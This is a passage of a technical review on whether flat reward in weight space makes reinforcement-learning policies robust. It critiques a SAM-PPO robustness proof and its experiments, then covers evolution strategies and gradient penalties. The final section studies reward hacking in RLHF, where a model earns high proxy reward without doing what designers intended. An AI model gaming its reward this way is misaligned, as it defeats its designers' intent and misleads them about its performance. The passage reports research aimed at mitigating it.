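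Still, weight and action perturbations of the same average size can have different effects, because a fixed weight change shifts the action in the same way whenever the plant returns to a given state. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Plappert and colleagues found that training with action noise got stuck on policies that flip the robot onto its back and wriggle forward. Weight noise of matched size helped training get past this behavior and reach much higher returns. On two other tasks, the methods performed about equally. The returns were measured without noise, so they show a difference in learning rather than in robustness.

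### Sizes taken from hardware

When the concern is how a chip stores the weights, the chip's number format determines how to measure the change. As with controller coefficients, fixed-point rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, while floating-point rounding changes it by at most a fixed proportion of its size. With m bits for the digits, this proportional limit is the adaptive limit with ρ = 2^−(m+1), so adaptive sharpness has a direct physical meaning for this kind of rounding.

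The table shows how far a change in w₂ alone can move f(1) under different limits, for weights of about the sizes shown.

| Limit on the change | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Length at most 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| At most 10% of each weight | 10% | 10% |
| Action change at most 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Fixed-point rounding to the nearest 0.01 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Floating-point rounding with 10 bits for the digits | 0.05% | 0.05% |

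The tenfold difference is real on the fixed-point chip. The two versions of f are the same function in exact arithmetic, but rounding affects one more than the other, so an engineer can reduce the error by rescaling the weights before rounding. The rescaling argument therefore doesn't count against measuring absolute weight changes when the hardware produces absolute errors.

If the size of the perturbation comes from the rounding error of particular hardware, the result applies only to that hardware. A policy that works after fixed-point rounding may fail on a chip with a larger rounding step or a different kind of error. If the engineer already knows the weights and the rounding rule, they can test the rounded policy directly instead of searching for a worst case. A range of perturbations is more useful when the errors vary between chips or when nobody has chosen the chip yet.

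### Which measures predict generalisation or robustness

Sharpness measures are often judged by how well they predict generalisation. Kwon and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with different settings. They calculated the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between sharpness and the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the loss on new data and on training data. The correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. When only the strength of weight decay varied, the correlations were −0.297 and 0.534 respectively. Weight decay shrinks weights during training, so this result suggests that differences in scale matter in ordinary networks as well as in constructed examples.

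The advantage did not carry over to larger models. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured adaptive sharpness in 56 image transformers and found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Sharpness often correlated with training settings such as the learning rate rather than with test error.

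da Silva and colleagues blame the symmetries that adaptive sharpness misses, and their corrected measure correlates strongly with generalisation in both image and language transformers. Ordinary sharpness still does badly on such models. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), it had a strong negative correlation with the loss gap for GPT-2 models trained with the common optimiser AdamW.

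Zhang, Sun and Liu instead measure how unevenly the curvature is spread across directions. If the curvatures in a layer are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, Rényi sharpness is

−[1/(1 − α)] log Σᵢ (λᵢ/Σⱼλⱼ)^α,

where α sets how much the largest curvatures count. On small image tasks, it predicted the generalisation gap better than ordinary or adaptive sharpness. The comparison reports the α with the highest correlation, which flatters the new measure, although the other two also benefited from a search over ρ. For choosing the size of a perturbation, Rényi sharpness has a more basic limitation. Dividing by the total makes it independent of rescaling, but also of the overall curvature. If every curvature rises 100-fold, the network can tolerate weight changes only a tenth as long, and its Rényi sharpness stays the same.

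Flatness would not be a reliable test of generalisation even if the two correlated well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies cases where some of the flattest two-layer ReLU networks fail to generalise. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models generalised perfectly on synthetic tasks.

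Resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input is closer to what a robust policy needs. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) scales weight changes to each layer and warns that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to track this resistance. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) concludes that flatness protects the network only close to the original input. Harmful inputs often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

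Opazo found that even the local guarantee of Walter and colleagues fails, because it omits the slope of the loss on individual examples. In the counterexample, three training examples have the same input, but two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The best prediction gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. At that prediction, the slopes average to zero, but none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by more than 210 times the amount the guarantee allows. Opazo also changed the last hidden layer's features in five trained image classifiers by up to 0.3% of their length, in the direction that raised the loss fastest. For every image, the loss rose by more than the curvature term predicted. Keeping the slope in the formula gives a valid bound.

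The same problem can arise for a policy whose average return is at a maximum. The return from each starting state can still have a nonzero slope with respect to the weights, so a small weight change may lower the return from some states and raise it from others while the average barely changes.

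## Does flat reward in parameter space imply robustness?

Lee and Yoon claimed in a talk at ICLR 2025 that if changes to a policy's weights leave its return unchanged, disturbances to its actions do too. This is the harder direction to prove, since an adversary that disturbs the actions can imitate a small weight change, but not the other way round. Their proof is wrong. In their experiments, policies trained to have a flat return withstood disturbances much better than ordinary policies did, but it isn't clear how much of that comes from flatness.

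### Training for a flat loss

Their training method, *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), comes from image classification, where Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it. Ordinary training minimises the loss L(w) at the weights w. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

min over w of the maximum over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e).

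Finding the exact worst change e would take a separate search at every training step, so Foret and colleagues approximate it. They calculate the gradient g at w, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and move the weights a distance ρ that way, to w + ρg/‖g‖. They recalculate the gradient there, go back to w, and take an ordinary training step with the new gradient. On the image set CIFAR-10, this lowered one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. Each SAM step needs two gradients, so they trained the runs without SAM for twice as long.

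The one-number plant, with a cost of x² + u² per step, can be solved exactly. If the gain k can be wrong by up to 0.3 in either direction, the worst cost with the optimal gain of 0.79 is 2.48. A gain of 0.84 lowers the worst cost to 2.30 and raises the cost by only 0.3% when k is exact. It also lowers the H-infinity norm from 2.15 to 2.05, so in this case guarding against gain errors also helps a little against pushes.

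### SAM combined with PPO

Lee and Yoon apply SAM to *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in rounds. Each round of the combined method has six steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. Estimate the advantage Â of each recorded action.
3. Calculate the gradient of the PPO loss. This loss is minus the average of min(rÂ, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)Â), where r is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than 20% in one round.
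4. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises this loss fastest.
5. Recalculate the gradient at the moved weights, using the same recorded data.
6. Go back to the original weights and update them with the new gradient.

PPO repeats steps 3 to 6 several times on the same data. Lee and Yoon's pseudocode leaves out the minus sign in step 3, but their other formulas include it.

The method never runs the perturbed policy in the simulator. It uses states that the unperturbed policy visited to estimate how much worse the perturbed one would perform, which is reliable only if the two policies behave similarly. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, point out that a short distance between two sets of weights doesn't guarantee similar behavior, so weights that look worse on the recorded data may not have a lower return. They limit the KL divergence between the two policies'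 action probabilities instead of the length of the weight change. This consistently beat the fixed-length version on four simulated tasks with five random seeds each. Their experiments cover failures during training but not disturbances afterwards.

Lee and Yoon set ρ to 0.008 for two of their three simulated robots and to 0.01 for the third. Their networks have more than 9,000 weights, so a change of length 0.01 alters a typical weight by only about 0.0001.

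### The two definitions

Let G(θ) be the expected return with weights θ. Lee and Yoon call θ* an *E-flat reward maximum* if

G(θ* + e) = G(θ*) for every change e with ‖e‖ ≤ E,

and some longer change lowers the return. They call a policy *Δ-action robust* if its return stays exactly the same whenever an error δ(t) with ‖δ(t)‖ ≤ Δ is added to each action, and some larger error lowers it. The errors can differ from step to step. This adapts the action-robust problem of Tessler and colleagues.

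The proposition is that an E-flat reward maximum is Δ*-action robust, where

Δ* ≤ ‖J(θ*)‖ E + O(E²).

J again contains derivatives with respect to the weights, here of the average action. The last term accounts for curvature in the network.

Taken literally, the definition of a flat maximum excludes the policies in the experiments, which use tanh units and draw their actions from a Gaussian distribution. If the sensor readings and rewards are bounded, the expected discounted return is an analytic function of the weights, meaning a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function that is constant on any ball is constant everywhere, so the return could not fall under larger changes to the weights, but the definition requires that it can. The definition needs a tolerance, such as a fall in return of at most 1%.

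A measured flatness radius depends on the tolerance used to define failure. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how large random weight changes could be before a policy could no longer perform its task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing randomly altered copies of it, withstood changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those trained with PPO did, depending on the definition of failure.

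### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes a Gaussian policy with a fixed covariance, and runs as follows:

1. A weight change e shifts the average action in state s by δ(s) = J(s)e, plus a term of order ‖e‖².
2. If ‖e‖ ≤ E, the shift is no larger than ‖J‖E + O(E²).
3. Because the covariance is fixed, shifting the average action by δ(s) is the same as adding δ(s) to every action.
4. The maximum is flat, so the return under e is unchanged. The return with the shifts δ(s) added to the actions is therefore unchanged too.
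5. The return is therefore unchanged under every sequence of shifts up to ‖J‖E + O(E²).

The proof is sound through step 4 if ‖J‖ is the largest value over all the states that matter. But step 4 covers only shifts that a single fixed weight change produces, and step 5 extends the conclusion to all shifts of the same size. The proof doesn't show that a weight change shorter than E can produce each of those shifts.

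The inequality in the proposition holds if E and Δ* are the largest values for which the return stays unchanged, but it gives an upper bound on robustness. Some weight change slightly larger than E lowers the return, and it shifts each action by at most about ‖J‖E. The policy therefore can't be robust to all action errors up to a size much above ‖J‖E, and it may fail under much smaller ones.

The formula also implies, oddly, that for a given E a policy is more robust when its actions are more sensitive to its weights, because a larger ‖J‖ gives a larger Δ*. Lee and Yoon suggest that weight decay, gradient clipping and SAM itself support their result by keeping ‖J‖ small, but by their formula a smaller ‖J‖ would shrink the guarantee unless E grew to compensate.

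They also argue that SAM solves the action-robust problem because both maximise a worst-case return. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes a similar parallel between SAM and training on adversarial inputs. But two worst-case problems can have different solutions if they allow different perturbations. For the one-number plant, a gain of 0.84 is best against gain errors of up to 0.3, while a gain of 1.20 gives the lowest H-infinity norm.

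### A counterexample with one parameter

The one-number plant starts at x = 1 with k = 0.5 and no noise. The return is 1 if the state after ten steps is within 0.1 of zero, and 0 otherwise. With the correct gain, the final state is 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, so the return is 1.

If k changes by e, the final state is (0.7 − e)¹⁰. This stays within 0.1 as long as 0.7 − e is at most 0.1^(1/10) = 0.794, so k can fall by 0.094. It can rise by much more, so the flatness radius E is 0.094. The derivative of the action with respect to k is −x, and the state never exceeds 1, so ‖J‖ is 1. The action is linear in k, so there is no O(E²) term. According to the proof, the policy should withstand every sequence of action errors up to 0.094.

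A constant action error d instead gives a final state of

0.7¹⁰ + d(1 − 0.7¹⁰)/0.3 = 0.028 + 3.24d,

which passes 0.1 once d exceeds 0.0222.

| Change | State after ten steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 1 |
| k lowered by 0.094 | 0.0996 | 1 |
| k raised by 0.094 | 0.007 | 1 |
| 0.022 added to every action | 0.0995 | 1 |
| 0.023 added to every action | 0.103 | 0 |
| 0.094 added to every action | 0.333 | 0 |

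The true tolerance is less than a quarter of the figure from the proof. The gain error does less harm because it shifts the first action by 0.094 but the tenth by only 0.012, whereas a constant error is as large at the tenth action as at the first.

The gap is much wider if the run lasts 50 steps and the final state has to be within 0.001 of zero. Then k can fall by 0.171, but a constant action error of just over 0.0003 causes failure, so the formula overstates the tolerance by a factor of more than 500.

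Flat reward still doesn't imply robustness when the actions have Gaussian noise, as the proof assumes. Suppose the noise on each action in the ten-step version has a standard deviation of 0.001. The chance of success stays above 99.9% for any change in k up to 0.09, but adding 0.023 to every action cuts it to about 2.5%.

### What would repair the claim

The proof would work if some weight change no longer than E could produce every sequence of action errors up to the promised size. Suppose a run visits N states. Stack the matrices J(s) for those states into one tall matrix, and let σ be the largest number such that weight changes of length 1 or less can produce every combined shift of length σ. If the rows are independent, σ is the matrix's smallest singular value. Errors of up to Δ at each step have a combined length of up to Δ√N, so to first order the policy withstands all errors up to

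Δ = σE/√N.

In the counterexample, one parameter cannot produce ten independent shifts, so σ is zero and there is no guarantee. Suppose instead that k is fixed and the parameters are ten offsets, one added to each action. Each offset shifts one action by its own size, so σ is 1. The policy succeeds under any change in the offsets with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.051, which guarantees a tolerance of 0.051/√10 = 0.016 per action. This is below the true limit of 0.022, while the original formula would give 0.051, which is above it.

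Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition with a useful σ. HalfCheetah, one of the robots in Lee and Yoon's experiments, has six motors and runs for 1,000 steps, so an adversary could alter 6,000 numbers in each run. The network's roughly 9,900 weights might be enough for one run, but ten different runs contain 60,000 such numbers, far more than the number of weights. Similar states also have nearly identical rows in the matrix, which makes σ very small. For a single run, the factor √N divides the guarantee by about another 32.

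The original formula is correct to first order for a single decision in a single state with one motor, because σ and ‖J‖ are then equal. It can fail with two motors. If a weight change of length 0.1 can shift one motor by 0.1 but the other by only 0.001, the formula gives a tolerance of 0.1 for both, although the flat region covers errors only up to 0.001 in the less sensitive motor.

A study of reward hacking, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adapts the proof to problems with one decision. It adds a tolerance by letting the return fall by up to L within the flat region. It also assumes that the rows of J are independent and that the reward is smooth, with a slope that changes by at most β per unit of action. If the average reward then falls by no more than L under every action error up to D, its slope at the policy's average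 action is at most

L/D + βD/2.

This step is valid, but it requires a *lower* bound on D, because L/D grows as D shrinks. The paper still has only the upper bound ‖J‖E. Replacing it with σE would repair the argument to first order for a single prompt, but with many prompts, one weight change again has to produce all the shifts at once.

One could also assume that the closed loop corrects errors quickly, which limits the effect of action errors in the running example. But the resulting guarantee comes from the loop's stability and does not use flatness.

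Lee and Yoon extend their claim to changes in the reward and the plant, but only informally. They argue that a changed plant leads to different states and so to different rewards, and that a flat maximum should tolerate small changes in reward. This doesn't follow either, because a flat maximum limits the effect of changing the weights while the reward function stays fixed. Even a policy with proven action robustness would be protected only against plant errors that have the same effect as some bounded action error.

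### Results on three simulated robots

The effect may be real even though the proof is flawed. Lee and Yoon trained policies for HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, with five random seeds per method and 100 evaluation runs per test. They compared SAM with ordinary PPO, with the adversarial training of Pinto and colleagues, and with Robust Natural Actor-Critic (RNAC), which trains for the worst plant in an uncertainty set. PPO and SAM trained without disturbances, except in the reward-noise test.

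The table gives the average return without and with each disturbance. The action noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the reward-noise test, the noise affected only the rewards during training, and the second number is the trained policy's return under normal conditions.

| Disturbance | Robot | PPO | Adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
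| | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
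| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| | Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → 5,134 |
| Reward noise in training | HalfCheetah | 4,820 → 3,688 | 5,620 → 4,617 | 6,530 → 5,990 |
| | Hopper | 3,150 → 2,945 | 3,124 → 2,993 | 3,505 → 3,377 |
| | Walker2d | 4,780 → 2,204 | 4,388 → 3,085 | 5,120 → 4,226 |

SAM had the highest return under every disturbance in the table, and it beat RNAC in all twelve tests. Some of its advantages over PPO were large. When the torso was 20% heavier, PPO's Walker2d policy lost 84% of its return, while SAM's lost none.

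SAM required little extra training time. It reached a return of 3,000 on Hopper in 590 seconds, compared with 547 for PPO and 2,411 for adversarial training.

The reward-noise test is about learning from bad data, which is a different problem from a disturbance during use. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) uses SAM to train policies from corrupted recordings.

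### How far to trust the comparison

SAM also raised the return without any disturbance, by 37% on HalfCheetah in the action-noise test. A policy that starts higher can score higher under noise without being less sensitive to it. One way to allow for this is the measure in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025), which divides the return under a disturbance by the normal return. Under action noise, the shares are:

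| Robot | PPO | Adversarial training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 31% | 68% | 76% |
| Hopper | 46% | 58% | 61% |
| Walker2d | 12% | 19% | 40% |

SAM still comes first on all three, but its lead over adversarial training is small except on Walker2d. If losses are counted in points instead, adversarial training lost less than SAM on Hopper (1,174 against 1,454).

In Lee and Yoon's smaller tests on two tasks with discrete actions, PPO and SAM had the same return without noise, so their losses can be compared directly. With noise in the action scores, PPO lost 36 of 500 points on CartPole and SAM lost 19, while on LunarLander PPO lost 25 of 200 and SAM lost 12. These results are better evidence of SAM's lower sensitivity than the HalfCheetah result, although 500 is the maximum return on CartPole, so the equal scores there may hide differences between the policies.

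The normal returns of adversarial training vary more between tests than they should. On HalfCheetah they are 4,996 in the action-noise test, 5,620 in the reward-noise test and about 6,560 in the other two, while PPO's stay between 4,723 and 4,837. The adversarially trained policy in the action-noise test may therefore have been unusually weak. A separate comparison on Hopper reports the same returns under action noise but different normal returns. With those normal returns, SAM lost 1,276 points and adversarial training lost 1,385, which reverses their order.

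The results tables have no error bars. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1,062 across ten HalfCheetah policies trained with a different algorithm. If the spread here is similar, an average over five seeds would have a standard error of about 475. SAM's lead of 3,480 over PPO under action noise is far larger than that, but its lead of 194 over adversarial training when the torso is heavier could easily be due to chance.

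Lee and Yoon repeated the experiment with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, but the results for mass and friction can't count as a replication because the figures for TRPO alone are identical to those for PPO alone. The figures for SAM with TRPO also match those for SAM with PPO almost exactly, except that on HalfCheetah each is 1,000 lower. The results under action noise differ between the two algorithms, and SAM again helped on all three robots.

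The choice of ρ may also favour SAM. Lee and Yoon compared five values on Hopper by testing the policies under action noise, the same kind of test used in the main results. Values of 0.001 and 0.005 gave little benefit, 0.01 did best, and training became unstable at 0.05 and 0.1. Elsewhere, however, they name 0.05 as the best value. Unlike Foret and colleagues, they also gave ordinary training no extra steps to compensate for SAM's second gradient.

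Finally, the proposition covers the worst possible errors, so these tests, which use random errors, don't check it. In the ten-step counterexample, drawing a new random error at each step with a standard deviation of 0.023 causes failure in about 1.3% of runs, while a constant error of 0.023 causes failure every time. A policy could therefore pass a test with random errors easily and still fail under a steady offset in one motor.

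The size of the noise has no known link to the theory either. Noise of 0.2 in each of HalfCheetah's six motors has a typical combined size of 0.49. A weight change of length 0.008 would shift the actions that far only if ‖J‖ were about 60, and Lee and Yoon don't report ‖J‖.

### Did flatness cause the improvement?

SAM did find flatter policies. Lee and Yoon measured the largest curvature of the return with respect to the weights, where lower means flatter.

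| Robot | PPO | SAM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 | 55-fold |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 | 27-fold |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 | 1.6-fold |

A second measure, based on random weight changes, also favoured SAM on all three robots. Under action noise, the gains in robustness followed the same order as the gains in flatness. The share of return that the policy kept rose by 45 percentage points on HalfCheetah, 27 on Walker2d and 16 on Hopper. This fits the claim, but three robots are very few. With a heavier torso, the share rose by 52 points on Hopper, where flatness barely changed, but by only 15 on HalfCheetah, where it changed most.

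Lee and Yoon measured flatness only for PPO and SAM. Adversarial training also made policies more robust, and if those policies were as sharp as PPO's, flatness couldn't be the whole explanation. A more direct test would be to train many policies to the same normal return by different methods, then check whether the flatter ones withstand disturbances better. Since curvature also depends on how a network's weights are scaled, the test would need a measure of flatness that corrects for this.

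Flatness and robustness could go together without either causing the other. In a small navigation task, Lee and Yoon's PPO policy took the shortest route to its goal, through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while the SAM policy kept further away from them. Near an obstacle, a small error in either the weights or the motors can cause a collision, and extra distance protects against both. A steadier gait could protect a walking robot in the same way. Flatness and robustness need not go together where weight errors and action errors do harm in different ways, as in the ten-step counterexample.

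### Plots of the reward surface

Lee and Yoon also plot flatness, using a method from *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022). The method starts from a trained policy, picks two random directions in weight space, and scales each part of a direction to match the size of the corresponding weights. It then tests the policy at many points on the plane through these directions and plots the return as height. Sullivan and colleagues did this for 27 common tasks, with at least 200,000 simulated steps per point. Easy tasks such as balancing a pole had broad plateaus, while tasks with rare rewards had flat or jagged surfaces. They repeated the plots with 18 random seeds on four of the tasks and got very similar results.

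In Lee and Yoon's plots, the surfaces around SAM policies look flatter than those around PPO policies, but the plots show only two random directions, which reveal little about the worst one. With 9,900 weights, a typical random direction has only about 1% of its length along the steepest direction, which is the one SAM perturbs. Sullivan and colleagues found that returns often change much faster along the gradient than in random directions, and sometimes drop sharply after a short distance, which they call a "cliff". They also warn that the choice of scale can make any maximum look like a cliff or a plateau.

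They were studying why training fails, and found that an older algorithm, A2C, often stepped off these cliffs while PPO avoided them. Lee and Yoon cite the work as a sign that flatter surfaces go with robust performance, but avoiding a collapse during training is different from withstanding a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, when the policy is in use. *Policy Optimization In A Noisy Neighborhood* comes closer to this second kind of robustness, because it looks for paths through weight space that lead away from regions where the return is erratic, towards more stable policies.

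### How later work uses the claim

Several later papers build on the result. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies SAM to language models, cites it as showing that flatter reward makes policies robust to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards, but Lee and Yoon's tests changed the plant and never gave the policy false readings of the state. An Asia Business Daily article, *“Excelling Without Experience”... UNIST Develops New AI Reinforcement Learning Technique*, describes tests on "actual robots", but all of Lee and Yoon's experiments are simulations.

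*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for a policy whose reward stays high under any change within a limited KL divergence, and distinguishes this from flatness in parameter space. The set of allowed changes doesn't depend on which behaviours a small weight change can produce, so this approach avoids the gap in Lee and Yoon's proof. The aim is to protect a language model against later fine-tuning, which actually changes the policy.

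## Training with perturbed parameters

Engineers can perturb a policy's parameters during training even if they expect those parameters not to change in deployment. The perturbation then has to produce a better policy, but it doesn't have to resemble any failure. Evidence of the improvement has to come from tests of something other than the perturbation. SAM trains against the worst nearby weights. Researchers have also tried averaging over random weight changes, rewarding random behaviour and penalising steep gradients. Much of the recent work aims to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

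### The averaged objective

Suppose each training run adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. Training then maximises the mean return

M(θ) = E[G(θ + σε)],

where ε is a vector of standard normal numbers. For small σ,

G(θ + σε) ≈ G(θ) + σ g·ε + ½σ² εᵀHε,

where g is the gradient of the return and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The middle term averages to zero because each component of ε is as likely to be positive as negative. In the last term, products of different components also average to zero and each squared component averages to 1. This leaves the sum of the diagonal entries of H, its *trace*:

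M(θ) ≈ G(θ) + ½σ² tr H(θ).

At a maximum the return curves downwards, so the trace is negative and sharper maxima lose more.

The trace sums the curvature over all directions, whereas the worst case depends on the direction with the most curvature. Suppose one maximum has a curvature of −100 in a single direction and another has a curvature of −1 in each of 100 directions. Random noise lowers the objective by 50σ² on average at both. The worst weight change of length ρ lowers it by 50ρ² at the first and only 0.5ρ² at the second.

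The approximation can give a finite mean cost when the true mean is infinite. In the one-number plant, with a cost of x² + u² per step and a starting state of 1, the total cost near the best gain is about 1.95 + 3.55δ², where δ is the error in the gain. By this formula, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the mean cost to 1.99, but the true mean is infinite because the noise sometimes pushes the gain below 0.2, where the loop is unstable. Discarding the unstable draws would still leave an infinite mean, because the cost grows like 0.52/(k − 0.2) as the gain k falls toward 0.2.

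Training would be unlikely to reveal this, because an unstable draw occurs less than once in 500 million. Limiting the length of runs avoids the problem by making every cost finite. Bounded noise also avoids it if every gain in the range is safely stable. If the error is uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3, a gain of 0.84 minimises both the average cost and the worst cost. Both are lowest where the cost is the same at the two ends of the range. With many parameters, minimising the average cost and minimising the worst cost generally lead to different policies.

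### Evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* improve the averaged objective without calculating any derivatives of the network. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied a simple version to language models with billions of weights. Each round has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different noise σεₙ to the weights of each.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its reward.
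3. Turn the rewards into scores Zₙ by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Move the original weights by α/N times the sum of Zₙεₙ, where α sets the step size.

The method works because the gradient of the averaged objective is

∇M(θ) = (1/σ) E[G(θ + σε) ε],

which the copies estimate by sampling. As σ shrinks, this becomes the ordinary gradient of the return. Any preference for flat maxima must therefore come from noise large enough to change the reward by more than the slope alone predicts.

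In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Joel Lehman and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether evolution strategies favor policies that tolerate noise in their weights. They trained simulated humanoids to walk, then added noise to the weights of the trained policies and measured the reward again. Policies trained with evolution strategies kept more of their reward than those trained with a policy-gradient method. The networks had nearly 167,000 weights, according to Qiu and colleagues. The comparison tested only noise in the weights, which evolution strategies also add during training, so it gives no evidence about gusts, faulty sensors or a changed plant.

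In a language model, the noise is large in total but tiny in any one direction. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, a standard gradient-based method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. The model had about 4 billion weights, and evolution strategies used 30 copies per round with σ = 0.0015. Each copy was about 95 from the original in weight space, while training on the first task with GRPO moved the model a total distance of 1.00. But along any single direction, the noise typically moves a copy by only 0.0015. A maximum that is sharp in only a few directions therefore loses very little on average, unless it is extremely narrow.

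Hoy and colleagues found that evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did on the first task, for nearly the same accuracy (75.1% against 74.5%). They explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions hardly affect the reward, so movement along them is noise, and its squared length after T rounds should be

α² d T/N,

where d is the number of weights. With their α of 0.00075, this predicts a distance of 87 after the first 100 rounds and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so almost all of the movement had nothing to do with the task.

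They also mixed the final weights from the two methods in different proportions. Accuracy didn't collapse at any mixture they tested, which suggests the two methods reached different parts of one broad region rather than a flat peak and a separate sharp one.

The extra weight movement can do harm. After the model trained on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. Evolution strategies did better, however, on a test of following instructions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports a progressive loss of earlier skills, with weight changes about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's. A model can therefore tolerate large random weight changes on its training task and still lose other abilities.

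### Rewarding random actions

*Entropy regularisation* adds a reward bonus for random actions, which perturbs the controls rather than the parameters. If a policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, the expansion above also applies to the action, and training penalises actions whose expected return falls steeply on either side.

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) tested whether the entropy bonus also protects against false readings. They used PPO to train 50 policies on each of two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, with ten policies at each of five bonus levels, including zero. The bonus fell to zero over the first quarter of training, so every policy finished training on the same objective. Training included no sensor noise.

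With noise added to the observations, policies trained with a bonus generally lost less performance than those trained without one. On the Lorenz system, robustness kept improving as the bonus grew, but on the other system it improved up to an intermediate bonus and then got worse. Unlike the humanoid experiment, this test measured robustness to a disturbance that deployed policies encounter.

The link to flatness is weaker. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues didn't measure the curvature of the return. They used the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which was generally lower for the more robust policies. For their Gaussian policies, this trace is the average of

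‖J‖²/s²,

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives of the average action with respect to the weights, and s is the standard deviation of the action noise (the same for every motor, for simplicity). The formula doesn't contain the reward. Doubling the action noise also cuts the trace to a quarter even if the network stays exactly the same, and an entropy bonus encourages more noise.

Another of their measurements suggests a simpler explanation. The product of the norms of the network's layers followed much the same pattern as robustness across the bonus levels. This product limits how strongly the network's output can respond to a change in its input, so a policy with smaller norms may react less to a false reading, whether or not its return is flat in weight space.

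### Penalising the gradient to prevent reward hacking

Training a language model usually relies on a *proxy reward*, such as a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The proxy is least reliable for responses unlike those used to build it. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's behaviour close to the original model's but also limits what it can learn.

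Ackermann and colleagues, in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead penalise the length of the gradient. They maximise

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, φ is the model's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. As in SAM, they recalculate the gradient after a small step along it. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing, and SAM is a special case with a particular choice of settings.

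Their argument for why this should help has three steps:

1. The penalty steers training towards flat maxima in weight space.
2. At a flat maximum, the model rarely produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, every such pair is a mistake by the proxy.

The second step builds on Lee and Yoon's proposition and has the gap described earlier. For the third step, Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the proxy's error. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between responses. Let P be the chance that two sampled responses are within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward, where K is greater than Lδ. The proxy's average error in predicting preferences, above the lowest possible error, is then at least

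2 [logistic(K) − logistic(Lδ)]² P,

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.13P.

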